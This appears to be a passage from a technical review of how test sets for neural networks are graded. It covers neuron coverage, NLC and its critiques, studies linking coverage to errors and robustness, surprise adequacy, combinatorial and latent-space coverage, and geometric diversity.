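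The same problem arises with transformers, which process text in small pieces called tokens and use attention modules to calculate how much each token should draw on the others. Ren and colleagues count the outputs of the attention modules and of the ordinary layers between them as neurons, but leave out the intermediate numbers in the attention calculation. Their choice is reasonable, but another team could choose differently and get a different percentage for the same test set.

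### NLC: measuring spread instead of counting

Yuan and colleagues (2023) object to classifying activations as yes or no, because a threshold hides every difference between activations on the same side of it, and a neuron below the threshold can still influence the output. Most older criteria are also computed one neuron at a time, although neurons in a layer tend to rise and fall together. Images of a single class may be enough to activate every neuron in a layer, after which adding other classes does not increase coverage.

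Their last complaint is that settings such as t and k strongly affect the results, and nobody knows how to choose them. They measured how much coverage the CIFAR-10 test images add to that of the training images. With a threshold of 0.25, neuron coverage barely rose. With k at 10, the number of top-k patterns rose by 10,000, the maximum possible, because every test image added a new one.

Yuan and colleagues set out eight requirements for a better criterion. It should measure continuous activations, correlations between neurons, the distribution of a layer's activations, and how densely these activations cluster. It should also be able to use the training data, run as fast matrix operations, update with little computation when a new test is added, and have no settings to choose.

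The criterion they designed to meet all eight is called *neural coverage*, or NLC. It uses covariance, which measures how far two quantities vary together. For neurons i and j in the same layer, with activations aᵢ and aⱼ, the covariance is

cᵢⱼ = E[(aᵢ − E[aᵢ])(aⱼ − E[aⱼ])],

where E is the average over the test inputs. When i and j are the same neuron, this is the variance, which measures how widely the neuron's activations spread. The score of a layer with m neurons is

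(1/m²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |cᵢⱼ|,

and NLC is the sum of the layers' scores. A test set gets a high score if it makes activations spread widely, separately or together.

In the small network, the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) give each neuron a variance of 2/9 and each pair a covariance of −1/9. The absolute values add up to 4/3, and dividing by 9 gives a score of 0.148. Adding the extreme input (2, 0) raises the score to 0.222. Adding (0.6, 0.6) instead of (2, 0) lowers the score from 0.148 to 0.108, because its activations are close to the average of the others.

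Yuan and colleagues knew that variance can fall, so they update the score only when it rises. If a new input would lower the score, the program ignores the input and restores the old value. With this rule, (0.6, 0.6) leaves NLC unchanged, as it does the threshold criteria.

### Three properties that counting guarantees

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that NLC lacks properties that any coverage criterion needs. The first is that adding tests must never lower the score. If the test set X is contained in Y, a coverage function f must satisfy

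f(X) ≤ f(Y).

The score must also not depend on the order of the tests, and it must have a known maximum so that developers can set a goal and decide when to stop.

Criteria that count neurons, sections or pairs have the first two properties because a goal that one test has reached stays reached. Criteria that report the share of goals reached also have a maximum of 100%, although some goals may be impossible to reach. When Pei and colleagues measured the time to reach 100%, they left out the fully connected layers because some neurons there were very hard to activate. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that full coverage is often impractical for ordinary software too, but developers can still choose a lower target and see how far they are from it.

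To show that NLC can fall, Kim and colleagues take one neuron and two tests, with activations of +10 and −10. The average is 0 and the variance is 100. Two more tests with activations of +5 and −5 bring the variance down to

(100 + 100 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 62.5.

The larger test set contains everything in the smaller one and may include interesting borderline cases, yet its score is lower.

The rule of keeping only increases prevents the score from falling but makes it depend on the order in which the four tests run. If the tests at ±10 run first, the score reaches 100 and the program ignores the tests at ±5. If the tests at ±5 run first, the score rises to 25, and the tests at ±10 then raise it to 62.5.

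Kim and colleagues measured this effect on three of the networks from the original evaluation, ResNet50, VGG16 and MobileNet. They computed NLC for the same test images in 20 random orders and compared the lowest score with the highest. The lowest was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest for CIFAR-10 and 7.46% to 10.42% below it for ImageNet, where VGG16 had the largest gap. Ren and colleagues also warn that the version of NLC that keeps only increases is sensitive to input order.

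A difference of 10% does not matter when two test sets have very different scores. In one of the original experiments, real ImageNet photographs raised the NLC of ResNet50 by about 6,006, while a set of noisy copies raised it by 113. But a developer checking whether 50 new tests have improved a set of 10,000 is looking for a much smaller difference, which the effect of test order could easily hide. Fixing the order would make the score repeatable, but the order would still be arbitrary.

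NLC also has no maximum, because activations can spread without limit. Yuan and colleagues found that ordinary test images raised NLC above its value on the training data by between 0.61 and 20,327.5, depending on the network. A tester cannot tell from either number how much remains untested. If a tester keeps running inputs close to the average, the variance stops rising even though much of the network's behaviour may be untested. This weakens Yuan and colleagues' suggestion that when the variance stops rising, the tests have explored nearly all of that behaviour.

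### One layer outweighs the rest

Adding up the layers' scores is also a problem because the last layer supplied more than 89% of the total in every combination of network and dataset that Kim and colleagues examined. Changes in the other layers therefore hardly affected the result. They consider the possible defence that later layers represent more abstract and meaningful features. Some earlier methods use only a late layer for this reason. But Yuan and colleagues set out to combine information from all layers, which the sum does not do.

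The size of a layer's activations is partly arbitrary. In a ReLU network, a developer can multiply a hidden layer's incoming weights and biases by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing any of the network's outputs. This makes the layer's activations ten times larger and its contribution to NLC a hundred times larger.

Kim and colleagues recommend reporting coverage separately for each layer, much as code coverage tools report it for each file. Developers could then see which layers have low coverage, but two test sets might no longer have a clear ranking, since one could score higher on the first layer and the other on the second.

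### The determinant as a replacement

The sum of absolute values also discards much of the information in the covariances. Kim and colleagues give an example with three neurons, each with a variance of 4. In one case, the second neuron has a covariance of 1 with each of the other two. In the other case, only the first and third neurons vary together, with a covariance of 2. The absolute values add up to 16 in both cases, counting each covariance twice because it appears in the table once for each order of the two neurons. Kim and colleagues also object to this double counting because it gives covariances more weight than variances.

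They propose using the determinant of the covariance table instead. The determinant is the product of the table's eigenvalues, which are the variances along the main directions in which the activations spread. It corresponds roughly to the volume of the cloud of points that the test inputs form. In the example, the determinant is 56 in the first case and 48 in the second, so it distinguishes them.

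Kim and colleagues present the determinant as a promising direction, not a full solution. It takes longer to compute for large layers and does not fix the main defects. For a layer with one neuron, the determinant is the variance, so the example with ±10 and ±5 still applies. The determinant has no maximum either.

Another weakness is that the determinant is zero whenever the activations do not spread in every direction. This happens if even one neuron outputs zero on every test, or if the test set has no more inputs than the layer has neurons. In the small network, the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have a determinant of zero, although each activates a different neuron.

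Kim and colleagues also considered two alternatives that require less computation: the sum of the variances, which leaves out how neurons vary together, and the largest eigenvalue, which measures variation in only one direction.

### A ranking assumed in advance

Kim and colleagues also dispute the evidence that NLC is better than the older criteria. Nobody knows the true coverage of a test set, so Yuan and colleagues built test sets they thought they could rank, then checked which criteria gave the same ranking.

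The first experiment compared the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with two sets of noisy copies of 100 of those images. One set contained 10,000 copies and the other 100,000. The researchers expected the real images to score highest and the 10,000 copies lowest. On ResNet50, NLC rose by 1.03 for the real images, 0.47 for the 100,000 copies and 0.05 for the 10,000 copies. K-multisection coverage, with k set to 100, rose by 8.5, 28.4 and 27.0 percentage points respectively.

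Yuan and colleagues conclude that scores on the older criteria depend on the number of images, not their diversity. Number cannot fully explain the scores, because the 10,000 copies scored three times as high as the 10,000 real images. The noise evidently moves activations into sections that ordinary photographs do not reach.

Kim and colleagues reply that images which look alike to a person may still be diverse for the network. They made a histogram of the activations each test set produces and measured its distance from the histogram for all the test images. Noisy copies of 100 randomly chosen images were about 200 times closer to the full set than copies of 100 images from a single cluster of similar ones. This shows that the choice of the 100 images matters, but it is weaker evidence that the copies are as diverse as the originals, because an average over 100 random images will usually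 resemble an average over all 10,000. Their more general objection, that diversity differs from coverage, is harder to answer. A diverse test set that consists mostly of unusual cases can leave ordinary behaviour untested.

The second experiment used adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that the network misclassifies them. Yuan and colleagues assumed that a set of these should score higher than a set of ordinary test images because it reveals more faults. Kim and colleagues reject this too, because in ordinary software one test that triggers a bug usually covers less code than a broad set of tests that all pass.

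Boundary coverage and strong activation coverage also ranked the adversarial sets above the ordinary one, so Yuan and colleagues added a check. They altered 1,000 test images in the same way but kept only alterations that left the network's answer unchanged. They expected this set to score above zero but below the full test set, and only NLC met that expectation in every case. Kim and colleagues argue that such images can still be useful, because the alterations push them towards the point where the network's answer would change. They ran CIFAR-10 test images altered in this way on 101 mutants of the model. The altered images exposed 46 mutants and the originals 44. This does not show that the altered images are better tests, but it also does not support a ranking based on the assumption that they are worse.

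Kim and colleagues do not object to the rest of the evaluation, in which NLC guided a program that generates tests. To compare criteria, they suggest building a series of test sets, each containing the one before, so that the correct order is known. They also recommend checking how the scores relate to the number of real or planted faults each test set detects.

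## Whether neuron coverage shows that a test set is good

Raising neuron coverage is worth the effort if test sets with higher coverage find more errors. Guo and colleagues say that coverage-guided testing rests on the assumption that tests are more likely to uncover errors when they explore more of a model's behaviour. Ma and colleagues offered early support for this assumption when they added adversarial examples to ordinary test images and found that most of their coverage scores rose. They concluded that higher coverage may indicate a better chance of finding defects.

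A rise in coverage may not show that a test set is better at finding errors. Most coverage scores cannot fall when a tester adds images, so adding images of any kind may raise them. Altered images may also produce unusual activations whether or not the network misclassifies them. To rule out these explanations, a study has to hold the number of tests constant and compare inputs that cause errors with equally unusual inputs that don't.

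### Errors within reach of every image

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) argues that adversarial examples exist throughout the finely divided space that coverage criteria define, while natural images are very sparse in it. If each neuron's output range is divided into ten sections, a network with only 100 neurons has 10¹⁰⁰ combinations, and 10,000 images can reach at most 10,000 of them. Because adversarial examples are so widespread, a tool that searches for them will find errors almost wherever it starts. Li and colleagues think this search, rather than high coverage, probably explains the errors that earlier tools reported.

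Two other papers from that year reached similar conclusions. In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Sekhon and Fleming (2019) could still find faulty behaviour on unusual inputs after neuron coverage had reached 100%. The title of Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) states their finding: *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. Robustness here means a network's ability to keep giving the right answer when somebody alters the input slightly.

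### Raising coverage on purpose

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, built test sets whose coverage they could turn up or down. They started from a standard attack, which looks for a small change δ to an image x that makes the network answer wrongly, and added a third term to the quantity it minimises:

α · L(x + δ) + ‖δ‖ + λ · D(x + δ).

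L is low when the network is wrong, and ‖δ‖ is the largest change to any pixel. D is high when a few neurons account for most of a layer's activation, so lowering D spreads the activation over more neurons and usually raises coverage. The weight λ ranged from 0 to 100,000.

They also added the coverage term to a second attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error, within a fixed limit. Their eight networks were four digit classifiers, two CIFAR-10 classifiers and two that predict steering angles from road images. They generated 2,095 test sets of 100 images each, so size could not affect the result.

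They then calculated how neuron coverage correlated with three properties of a test set, repeating the calculation for different networks, attacks and coverage thresholds. They counted a correlation of 0.7 or more as strong.

| Property of the test set | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Realism of the images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
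| Balance among the predicted classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The 0.7 standard is strict, since a criterion with a reliable correlation of 0.5 could still be useful. The correlation between coverage and errors found was between 0.52 and 0.59 for ResNet56 in five of its eight combinations of attack and threshold. But it was −0.83 in one combination for DenseNet121, and the averages across networks were mostly close to zero. A tester with a new network would not know whether raising its coverage was likely to reveal more errors or fewer.

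The average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% without the coverage term to 35% at its highest weight. This is weaker evidence than the correlations, because adding any second goal to a search will usually make it do worse on the first. Harel-Canada and colleagues did not compare the coverage term with an unrelated term.

Their experiment on the balance of the network's predictions shows how a program can raise coverage without testing anything new. They took 300 digits that the network classified correctly, 30 of each kind, and altered them until coverage was about 40% higher. The network then classified 45% of the altered images as 8s. Unaltered 8s tend to activate more neurons than other digits, so the program could raise coverage by making other digits look like 8s to the network.

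Harel-Canada and colleagues also examined images from two earlier coverage-guided tools, DeepXplore and DeepTest. Many of the road scenes had turned completely white but kept their original steering angles as labels. Nobody could steer correctly from a blank image, so a wrong answer on one does not show a fault in the network.

Harel-Canada and colleagues also question whether the neuron is the right unit for measuring coverage. Earlier work on visualising networks had found single neurons that respond to cats, foxes and cars alike. Even if each neuron did detect only one feature, a picture with both a car and a stop sign would activate the neurons for both, so scenes with only one of them could remain untested. They warn against making neuron coverage the sole objective when generating tests, though they don't call it useless.

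### Coverage and the quality of the model

In ordinary software, tests reveal bugs, developers fix them, and the program improves. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, tested whether eight image classifiers, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or photographs of house numbers, improved in a similar way. They generated adversarial examples and added those that raised coverage most to the training data, in ten steps of 250 images. After each step, they retrained the network and assessed it on 11 measures based on adversarial examples, such as the share it misclassified.

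None of the 11 robustness measures improved steadily from one version to the next, although they should have if higher coverage led to better models. Yan and colleagues also correlated these measures with 12 coverage measures, five of which were neuron coverage at different thresholds, and every correlation lay between −0.4 and 0.4.

This experiment does not directly test the original claim, because it varies the coverage of the training data, whereas a tester uses coverage to judge a test set. Some of the scores also started above 98%, which left them little room to rise.

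In a second experiment, Yan and colleagues compared PGD with DeepHunter, a tool that blurs, rotates or otherwise alters images and uses coverage to guide the search. Each method produced 1,000 images per network. PGD's images fooled seven of the eight networks at least 99.8% of the time and the eighth 88.7% of the time. DeepHunter's success rates ranged from 61.7% to 94.4%. DeepHunter also made much larger changes to individual pixels, although Yan and colleagues acknowledge that pixel differences are a poor measure for a tool that rotates and shifts whole images.

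They then modified the gradient-based attack so that its images would change coverage as little as possible. The modified attack still succeeded almost every time, so a tester can find large numbers of these errors without raising coverage.

The experiment also supports the suspicion that some scores merely reflect the number of tests. The number of top-k patterns rose almost linearly as Yan and colleagues added images, and about equally fast for adversarial and unaltered images.

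In the seven networks that trained properly, retraining on coverage-guided images raised accuracy on such images by between 1.1 and 6.9 percentage points, but accuracy under a PGD attack stayed at 1.1% or less. Retraining on PGD images raised accuracy under PGD to between 9.6% and 50.6%, but changed accuracy on coverage-guided images by only −5.2 to +3.4 points.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated the study with nine models and four datasets. Again, quality did not rise steadily with coverage, and gradient-based attacks found significantly more failures than coverage-guided tools. Retraining on examples that raised coverage was not significantly better than retraining on other examples by any of the 11 measures.

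### Errors and harmless noise in language models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from studies of image networks. Ren and colleagues tested seven criteria on transformers: neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, boundary coverage, strong activation coverage, the original NLC, the version of NLC that keeps only increases, and causality-aware coverage. Causality-aware coverage estimates the share of neuron-to-neuron connections whose influence the tests reveal.

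Their introduction mentions five models and four tasks, but their setup lists six of each. The models range from ALBERT, with 12 million parameters, to a Llama model with 7 billion. The main tables cover BERT, T5 and Llama-2. Four of the tasks are classification, such as judging the sentiment of a review, and the other two are translation and summarisation.

Ren and colleagues started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly. To separate the effect of errors from the effect of new inputs, they added either 5,000 altered copies that the model still classified correctly or 5,000 that it misclassified. In their example, changing "How" to "Htow" left the model's answer unchanged, while changing "medicine" to "medicwne" made it wrong.

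The two additions raised coverage by nearly the same amount. In models that only generate text, such as Llama, boundary coverage rose by 21.6 percentage points with harmless noise and by 22.1 with errors. Averaged over all criteria and model types, errors added only 0.32% more coverage than noise according to the abstract and the stated finding, or 0.28% according to a calculation in the results. The difference was statistically significant in 16 of 33 comparisons, but a tester who sees coverage rise by 22 points cannot tell whether the new inputs caused any errors.

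The criteria did better at recognising variety. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 original texts with two sets made mostly of noisy copies of a small subset, one of 5,000 texts and one larger. They expected the originals to score highest and the smaller set of copies lowest. On classification tasks, they reported this order in 26 of 33 combinations of model, criterion and criterion setting, though the printed scores show it in 25. On the two text-generation tasks, they found it in 18 of 22. Boundary, strong activation and causality-aware coverage produced the expected order every time.

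The larger set of copies usually scored below the originals, so the number of tests cannot be the whole explanation. But Yuan and colleagues had found the reverse for k-multisection coverage on images, so the result may not hold for every kind of network. The expected order also depends on the assumption that a varied test set must have higher coverage, which Kim and colleagues reject.

Other evidence on variety is less favourable. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) measured coverage on several small image classifiers and on TaxiNet, a network that helps an aircraft follow the centre line of a runway. They conclude in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* that many of the coverage criteria are insensitive to functional diversity and to defects.

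Ren and colleagues also checked whether coverage reflects the balance of categories. They expected 2,500 texts from one class to score lowest, 5,000 from the same class to score higher, and 5,000 split evenly between two classes to score highest. The scores followed this order in 30 of 33 combinations. But the model had classified all of these texts correctly, so a tester could have ranked the three sets perfectly by counting the texts and the model's answers, without examining any neurons. Coverage can also get so close to its maximum that a larger or more balanced set can barely score higher. At a threshold of 0.25, the 2,500 texts from one class already activated 99.9% of BERT's neurons.

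Finally, Ren and colleagues used coverage to guide the generation of new texts. They produced 10,000 texts from 1,000 by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses or repeating words. The coverage-guided methods kept any text that raised coverage and edited it again. The table shows the results for classification.

| Guidance | Texts that caused errors (of 10,000) | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
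| None | 1,589 | not given |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
| All three together | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

With all three criteria, the share of texts that caused errors rose by 4.56 percentage points, from 15.89% to 20.45%. Neuron coverage alone added only 0.15 points. The abstract also gives the gain as 4.56 points, but the introduction's figure of 3.35% does not match the results.

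The combined gain is 29% more errors for the same number of texts, but some of the additional errors may come from larger changes to the texts rather than from coverage. Guided texts can accumulate several rounds of edits, while the unguided method, as Ren and colleagues describe it, edits the original texts. A fairer baseline would keep edited texts at random and edit them again. The table gives no time for unguided editing, so it is also unclear which method finds more errors per second.

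### Adversarial examples as stand-ins for faults

Most of these studies count a successful attack as an error found, or treat resistance to attack as quality. The findings against coverage therefore depend on how well these measures reflect actual errors and quality.

Adversarial examples are useful partly because a small alteration should not change the right answer, so nobody has to label the altered image. The errors they reveal also matter in themselves if an attacker can tamper with the system's inputs.

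However, adversarial examples have serious weaknesses as a way of grading test sets. An adversarial copy of a 7 is the same 7 that was already in the test set with a few pixels altered, whereas Pei and colleagues' face with a red nose is a new situation. A criterion could therefore be good at revealing missing situations even if adversarial examples affect it no more than harmless noise does. And if PGD succeeds on almost any image, the number of successes depends on how hard the attack searches and would be about the same for a careless test set as for a careful one.

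The retraining results of Yan and colleagues support the same conclusion. Training that removed one kind of adversarial example barely helped against the other, though it should have helped if adversarial examples represented a model's faults in general. Yan and colleagues also argue that a failure on a heavily distorted image isn't evidence of a poor model, just as a crash on an input that violates a program's stated conditions isn't evidence of a poor program.

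Defenders of coverage can use these points against the critical studies, but Ma and colleagues' early support for the finer criteria also came from adversarial examples. If such examples are a poor substitute for faults, the evidence for coverage is lost along with much of the evidence against it, and the claim that higher coverage means better tests is unproven rather than refuted. This makes little practical difference to a safety case, because the developer still has no grounds for relying on the score. Some researchers use mutants instead of adversarial examples as substitutes for faults.

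### Unexecuted lines and inactive neurons

Researchers have argued about code coverage in much the same way. Yan and colleagues cite ten works for the view that higher code coverage goes with better software. Harel-Canada and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes, *Coverage is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, and Yang and colleagues mention similar doubts. The number of tests complicates this dispute too, because adding tests to a set never lowers its coverage or the number of bugs it finds. The two may therefore rise together even if coverage itself contributes nothing.

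But code coverage is useful regardless of any correlation, because a test cannot expose a fault in a line it never runs. An unexecuted line is therefore a definite gap in the tests.

Neural networks offer a partial parallel. If a ReLU neuron outputs zero on every test, its outgoing weights have not affected any result, so the tests provide no evidence about them. A tester who finds many such neurons has a reason to look for different inputs. This reasoning works only for a threshold of zero, because a neuron below a higher threshold can still affect the output. At zero, the unaltered images in Harel-Canada and colleagues' study already activated between 68% and 96% of the neurons, depending on the network. In four of the eight networks, the figure was about 95% or 96%, leaving few inactive neurons to find.

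Gaps in neuron coverage are also harder to close than gaps in code coverage. A programmer can read the condition above an unexecuted line and write an input that meets it. An inactive neuron has no such readable condition, and it may respond only to images that the system will never receive.

High coverage offers even less assurance. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) explains that neuron coverage is based on the features a model learned in training, so a high score may only mean that the test set shares the training set's biases. If neither set contains snow, for example, the network may have no neuron that responds to snow, and the test set can activate every neuron without including a snowy road. To find the omission, a tester has to compare the test images with actual road conditions.

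## Measuring how well the tests cover the space of inputs

Researchers have to reduce each image to a simpler description before they can compare test images with a model's training images or with those it may receive in use. *Surprise adequacy* describes each image by the activations it produces in the network being tested. Combinatorial coverage uses factors that a person has named, such as weather and lighting. Latent-space coverage and geometric diversity use features that a second network has learned.

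### Surprise adequacy

*Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) is based on the idea that a network is more likely to make mistakes on inputs unlike its training data. The method runs an input x through the network and records the activations, usually in a single layer, as a list of numbers α(x) called the activation trace. The input's surprise measures how far this trace lies from the traces of the training data.

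The likelihood-based version estimates how densely the training traces are packed around the new one:

f(x) = (1/m) × Σᵢ K(α(x) − α(xᵢ)) and LSA(x) = −log f(x).

Here x₁ … xₘ are the training examples, and K is a bell-shaped function that is largest when two traces coincide. When fewer training traces lie near the trace of x, the density f is lower and the surprise is higher. For a classifier, Kim, Feldt and Yoo use only the training examples that the network puts in the same class as x, because an image may be ordinary compared with the whole training set but unusual among images classified as 7s.

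The distance-based version works only for classifiers. Suppose the network labels a new image as a 7. Among the training images that it also labels as 7s, the tester finds the one with the closest trace, xₐ. Then the tester finds the training image closest to xₐ that the network puts in any other class, x_b, and computes

DSA(x) = ‖α(x) − α(xₐ)‖ / ‖α(xₐ) − α(x_b)‖.

If the new image is 2 away from xₐ, and xₐ is 4 away from x_b, the surprise is 2/4 = 0.5. If x_b, the nearest example of another class, were only 1 away from xₐ, the surprise would be 2, because the new image would be twice as far from xₐ as x_b is. A network that predicts steering angles has no classes, so a tester has to use the likelihood-based version.

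To grade a whole test set T, the tester divides the range from 0 to an upper limit U into n equal buckets. *Surprise coverage* is the share of buckets that contain at least one test input:

SC(T) = (number of buckets with at least one input) / n.

For the distance-based version, Kim, Feldt and Yoo set the upper limit U to 2 and the number of buckets n to 1,000. Each bucket is then 0.002 wide, and an image with a surprise of 0.5 falls in the 250th. Each input can fill only one bucket, so full coverage takes at least 1,000 tests. The upper limit is necessary because surprise has no maximum. A traffic sign would have a very high surprise for a classifier of animal photographs but would be useless as a test.

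Surprise coverage has the three properties that Kim and colleagues found missing from NLC in their 2026 critique (Jinhan Kim led both papers). Adding tests never lowers the score, their order makes no difference, and the maximum is 100%. However, surprise coverage reduces each input to one number. A snowy road and a flooded road may be equally far from the training data, in which case they fall into the same bucket and testing both scores no higher than testing one.

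### Different layers and different training runs

Kim, Feldt and Yoo tried the method on classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and on two networks that predict steering angles. Both classifiers were less accurate on images with higher surprise. The researchers then checked whether surprise alone could distinguish adversarial examples from ordinary test images. They measured this by the area under the curve (AUC), where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. With the distance-based version and all neurons, the AUC across five attacks ranged from 0.97 to 0.99 on MNIST and from 0.72 to 0.93 on CIFAR-10.

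The choice of layer strongly affects these results. The table gives the AUC of the likelihood-based version on the CIFAR-10 network for two of the attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and a variant of the basic iterative method (BIM-B).

| Layer | FGSM | BIM-B |
|---|---|---|
| First pooling layer | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Third pooling layer | 0.63 | 1.00 |

A tester who chose the layer that performed best on one attack would therefore do badly on the other. In the last hidden layer of the MNIST network, the AUC for a third attack fell to 0.38 because that attack's adversarial examples were less surprising there than ordinary digits.

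Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, repeated part of the evaluation on 100 separately trained digit classifiers with the same design. They used adversarial examples and realistic corruptions, such as a change in contrast. The distance-based version had an average AUC of 0.97 on adversarial examples and 0.84 on corrupted images, and the likelihood-based version had 0.92 and 0.78.

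The averages don't show the differences between networks that ought to be equivalent. On adversarial examples, the AUC of the likelihood-based version ranged from 0.88 to 0.96 because of chance in training alone. Weiss and colleagues recommend computing it on several trained networks and averaging the results. This is useful for comparing methods, but a manufacturer installs one network and needs a score for that network.

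The number of training examples mainly affects speed. Comparing 10,000 test images with 60,000 training images can take up to 600 million distance calculations. Weiss and colleagues rewrote the program and cut the distance-based version's running time on a laptop from 4 minutes 44 seconds to 13 seconds. They also found that the distance-based version needed only a random third of the training images to keep its AUC on adversarial examples within 1% of the full result, while the likelihood-based version needed about half. They tested only on MNIST, which is small and clean, so a noisier dataset may need a larger sample.

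These results show that surprise can pick out unusual images, but they do not show whether a test set with high surprise coverage finds more faults. When Kim, Feldt and Yoo added 5,000 adversarial examples to the 10,000 MNIST test images, distance-based surprise coverage rose from 46.0% to 72.3%. As with the early evidence for neuron coverage, the rise may reflect only how many images were added and how unusual they were.

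### Combinations of named factors

Combinatorial testing starts from a list of factors and the values each can take. For a car's camera, a tester might write down:

- weather: clear, rain or snow;
- light: day, dusk or night;
- road: motorway, country road or city street;
- traffic: none, light or heavy;
- lens: clean, wet or dirty.

These five factors with three values each give 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Testing them all may be impractical, so the tester can instead cover every pair of values from different factors, such as snow with night, or rain with a dirty lens. There are 10 ways to choose two factors and 9 pairs of values for each choice, which makes 90 pairs. Each test has a value for every factor and so covers 10 pairs, which means at least nine tests are needed.

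Nine is only a lower limit. Nine tests could cover all 90 pairs only if no pair occurred twice, and each value would then appear in exactly three tests. Each test would share its weather with two others, its light with two others, and so on, making ten across the five factors. Those ten would all have to be different tests, because two tests that agree on two factors repeat a pair. There are only eight other tests, so nine are not enough. The smallest set that works has 11 tests, still far fewer than the 243 possible combinations.

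The number of factors in each combination is called the interaction strength, t. With k factors of v values each, the number of combinations to cover is

C(k, t) × vᵗ,

where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t factors out of k. For triples in the example, this gives 10 × 27 = 270 combinations and a minimum of 27 tests. *Combinatorial coverage* is the share of these combinations that a test set contains. If the missing ones include snow with a dirty lens, the tester knows what to photograph next.

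The required strength depends on how many factors must coincide before the model fails. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* borrows a finding from combinatorial testing of ordinary software, that combinations of a few parameters can reveal faults very effectively. This is plausible for hand-written code because programmers usually write conditions that involve only a few variables. A neural network mixes all the pixels over many layers, so there is no similar reason to expect its failures to depend on just two or three factors.

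*Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) criticises one existing method for supporting only pairs, on the grounds that inputs in real systems typically interact in much larger groups. A tester who wants to rely on pairs for a particular network should therefore check its known failures. If the network fails in snow at night whatever the state of the lens, covering every pair is enough to expose the problem, but if it fails only when the lens is also dirty, those tests may miss it.

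Even at the right strength, one test per combination is weak evidence. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) notes that many models' outputs vary at random, so testing a combination once may be inadequate. Images within a combination also differ, so a network that misreads a tenth of snowy night scenes will pass a single test of that combination nine times out of ten. The paper also notes that combinatorial coverage usually compares the tests with a fixed list of possible combinations, while the inputs in use may differ from those in training and testing.

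### Coverage of a latent space

A tester who has no list of factors can use a program to learn them from the training data. The usual tool is a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called latent variables, and the decoder approximately rebuilds the image from them. In a VAE for handwritten digits, one variable might represent stroke thickness, but the tester cannot control which features the variables represent.

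*Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) applies combinatorial coverage to the latent variables of a variational autoencoder (VAE). Each variable roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so a tester can divide its range into k sections of equal probability. With three sections, the cuts are at about −0.43 and 0.43. Full coverage requires at least one test for every combination of sections. With three sections per variable, a VAE with six variables needs at least 3⁶ = 729 tests, and one with 32 variables needs about 1.9 quadrillion.

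Dola, Dwyer and Soffa's *Input Distribution Coverage* avoids this explosion by covering combinations of only a few variables at a time. With 32 variables of three sections each, there are 4,464 pairs to cover. The method first uses a detector to discard images unlike the training data, then encodes the remaining images and measures which combinations they cover. The detector stops a tester from raising the score with meaningless images, as can happen with neuron coverage.

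Whoever trains the VAE must choose the number of latent variables, because no method exists for finding which features a dataset contains. *TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) used six for MNIST and 64 for both small photographs of house numbers and ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories of much more varied pictures. A score of 80% therefore means something different for each VAE.

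Input distribution coverage also does not depend on the model under test. Two classifiers get the same score for the same images, even if one is far more likely to fail on the missing combinations. Testers can therefore use the score without access to the model's internals, but they cannot use it to direct tests to a particular model's weaknesses.

*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models* (Dola) reports that the measure is more sensitive to the diversity of features in a test set than earlier coverage measures are. *CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) describes a companion tool that chooses combinations in the latent space and decodes them into new test images. These images achieve full coverage, as expected, because the tool selects them using the same kind of combination that the score counts.

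*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) develops this approach further. It uses a type of autoencoder that replaces the continuous variables with a fixed set of codes, and looks for test inputs that are close to the training data but distinct from it. These tests can cover familiar conditions more thoroughly, but they are not designed to reach conditions missing from the training data.

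### Geometric diversity

*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, by Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, measures how much the images in a test set differ from one another. A network called VGG-16, already trained on ImageNet, turns each image into a list of features, which the researchers rescale to lie between 0 and 1. If V is the table with one row of features per image, and Vᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged, the *geometric diversity* of the test set S is

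G(S) = det(V × Vᵀ).

G is the square of the volume that the rows span when drawn as arrows. With two features, images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) span a square with an area of 1, so G is 1. Images with features (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) are more alike and span an area of 0.6, so G is 0.36. Two identical images span no area, so G is 0.

Testers therefore have to remove duplicates first, and the test set cannot contain more images than there are features. Like NLC, geometric diversity can fall when a tester adds an image. For example, an image with the feature vector (1, 0) has a score of 1 on its own, and adding an image with the vector (0.8, 0.6) lowers the score to 0.36. Testers can use the measure to choose between two sets of 200 images, but not to decide whether 200 images are enough.

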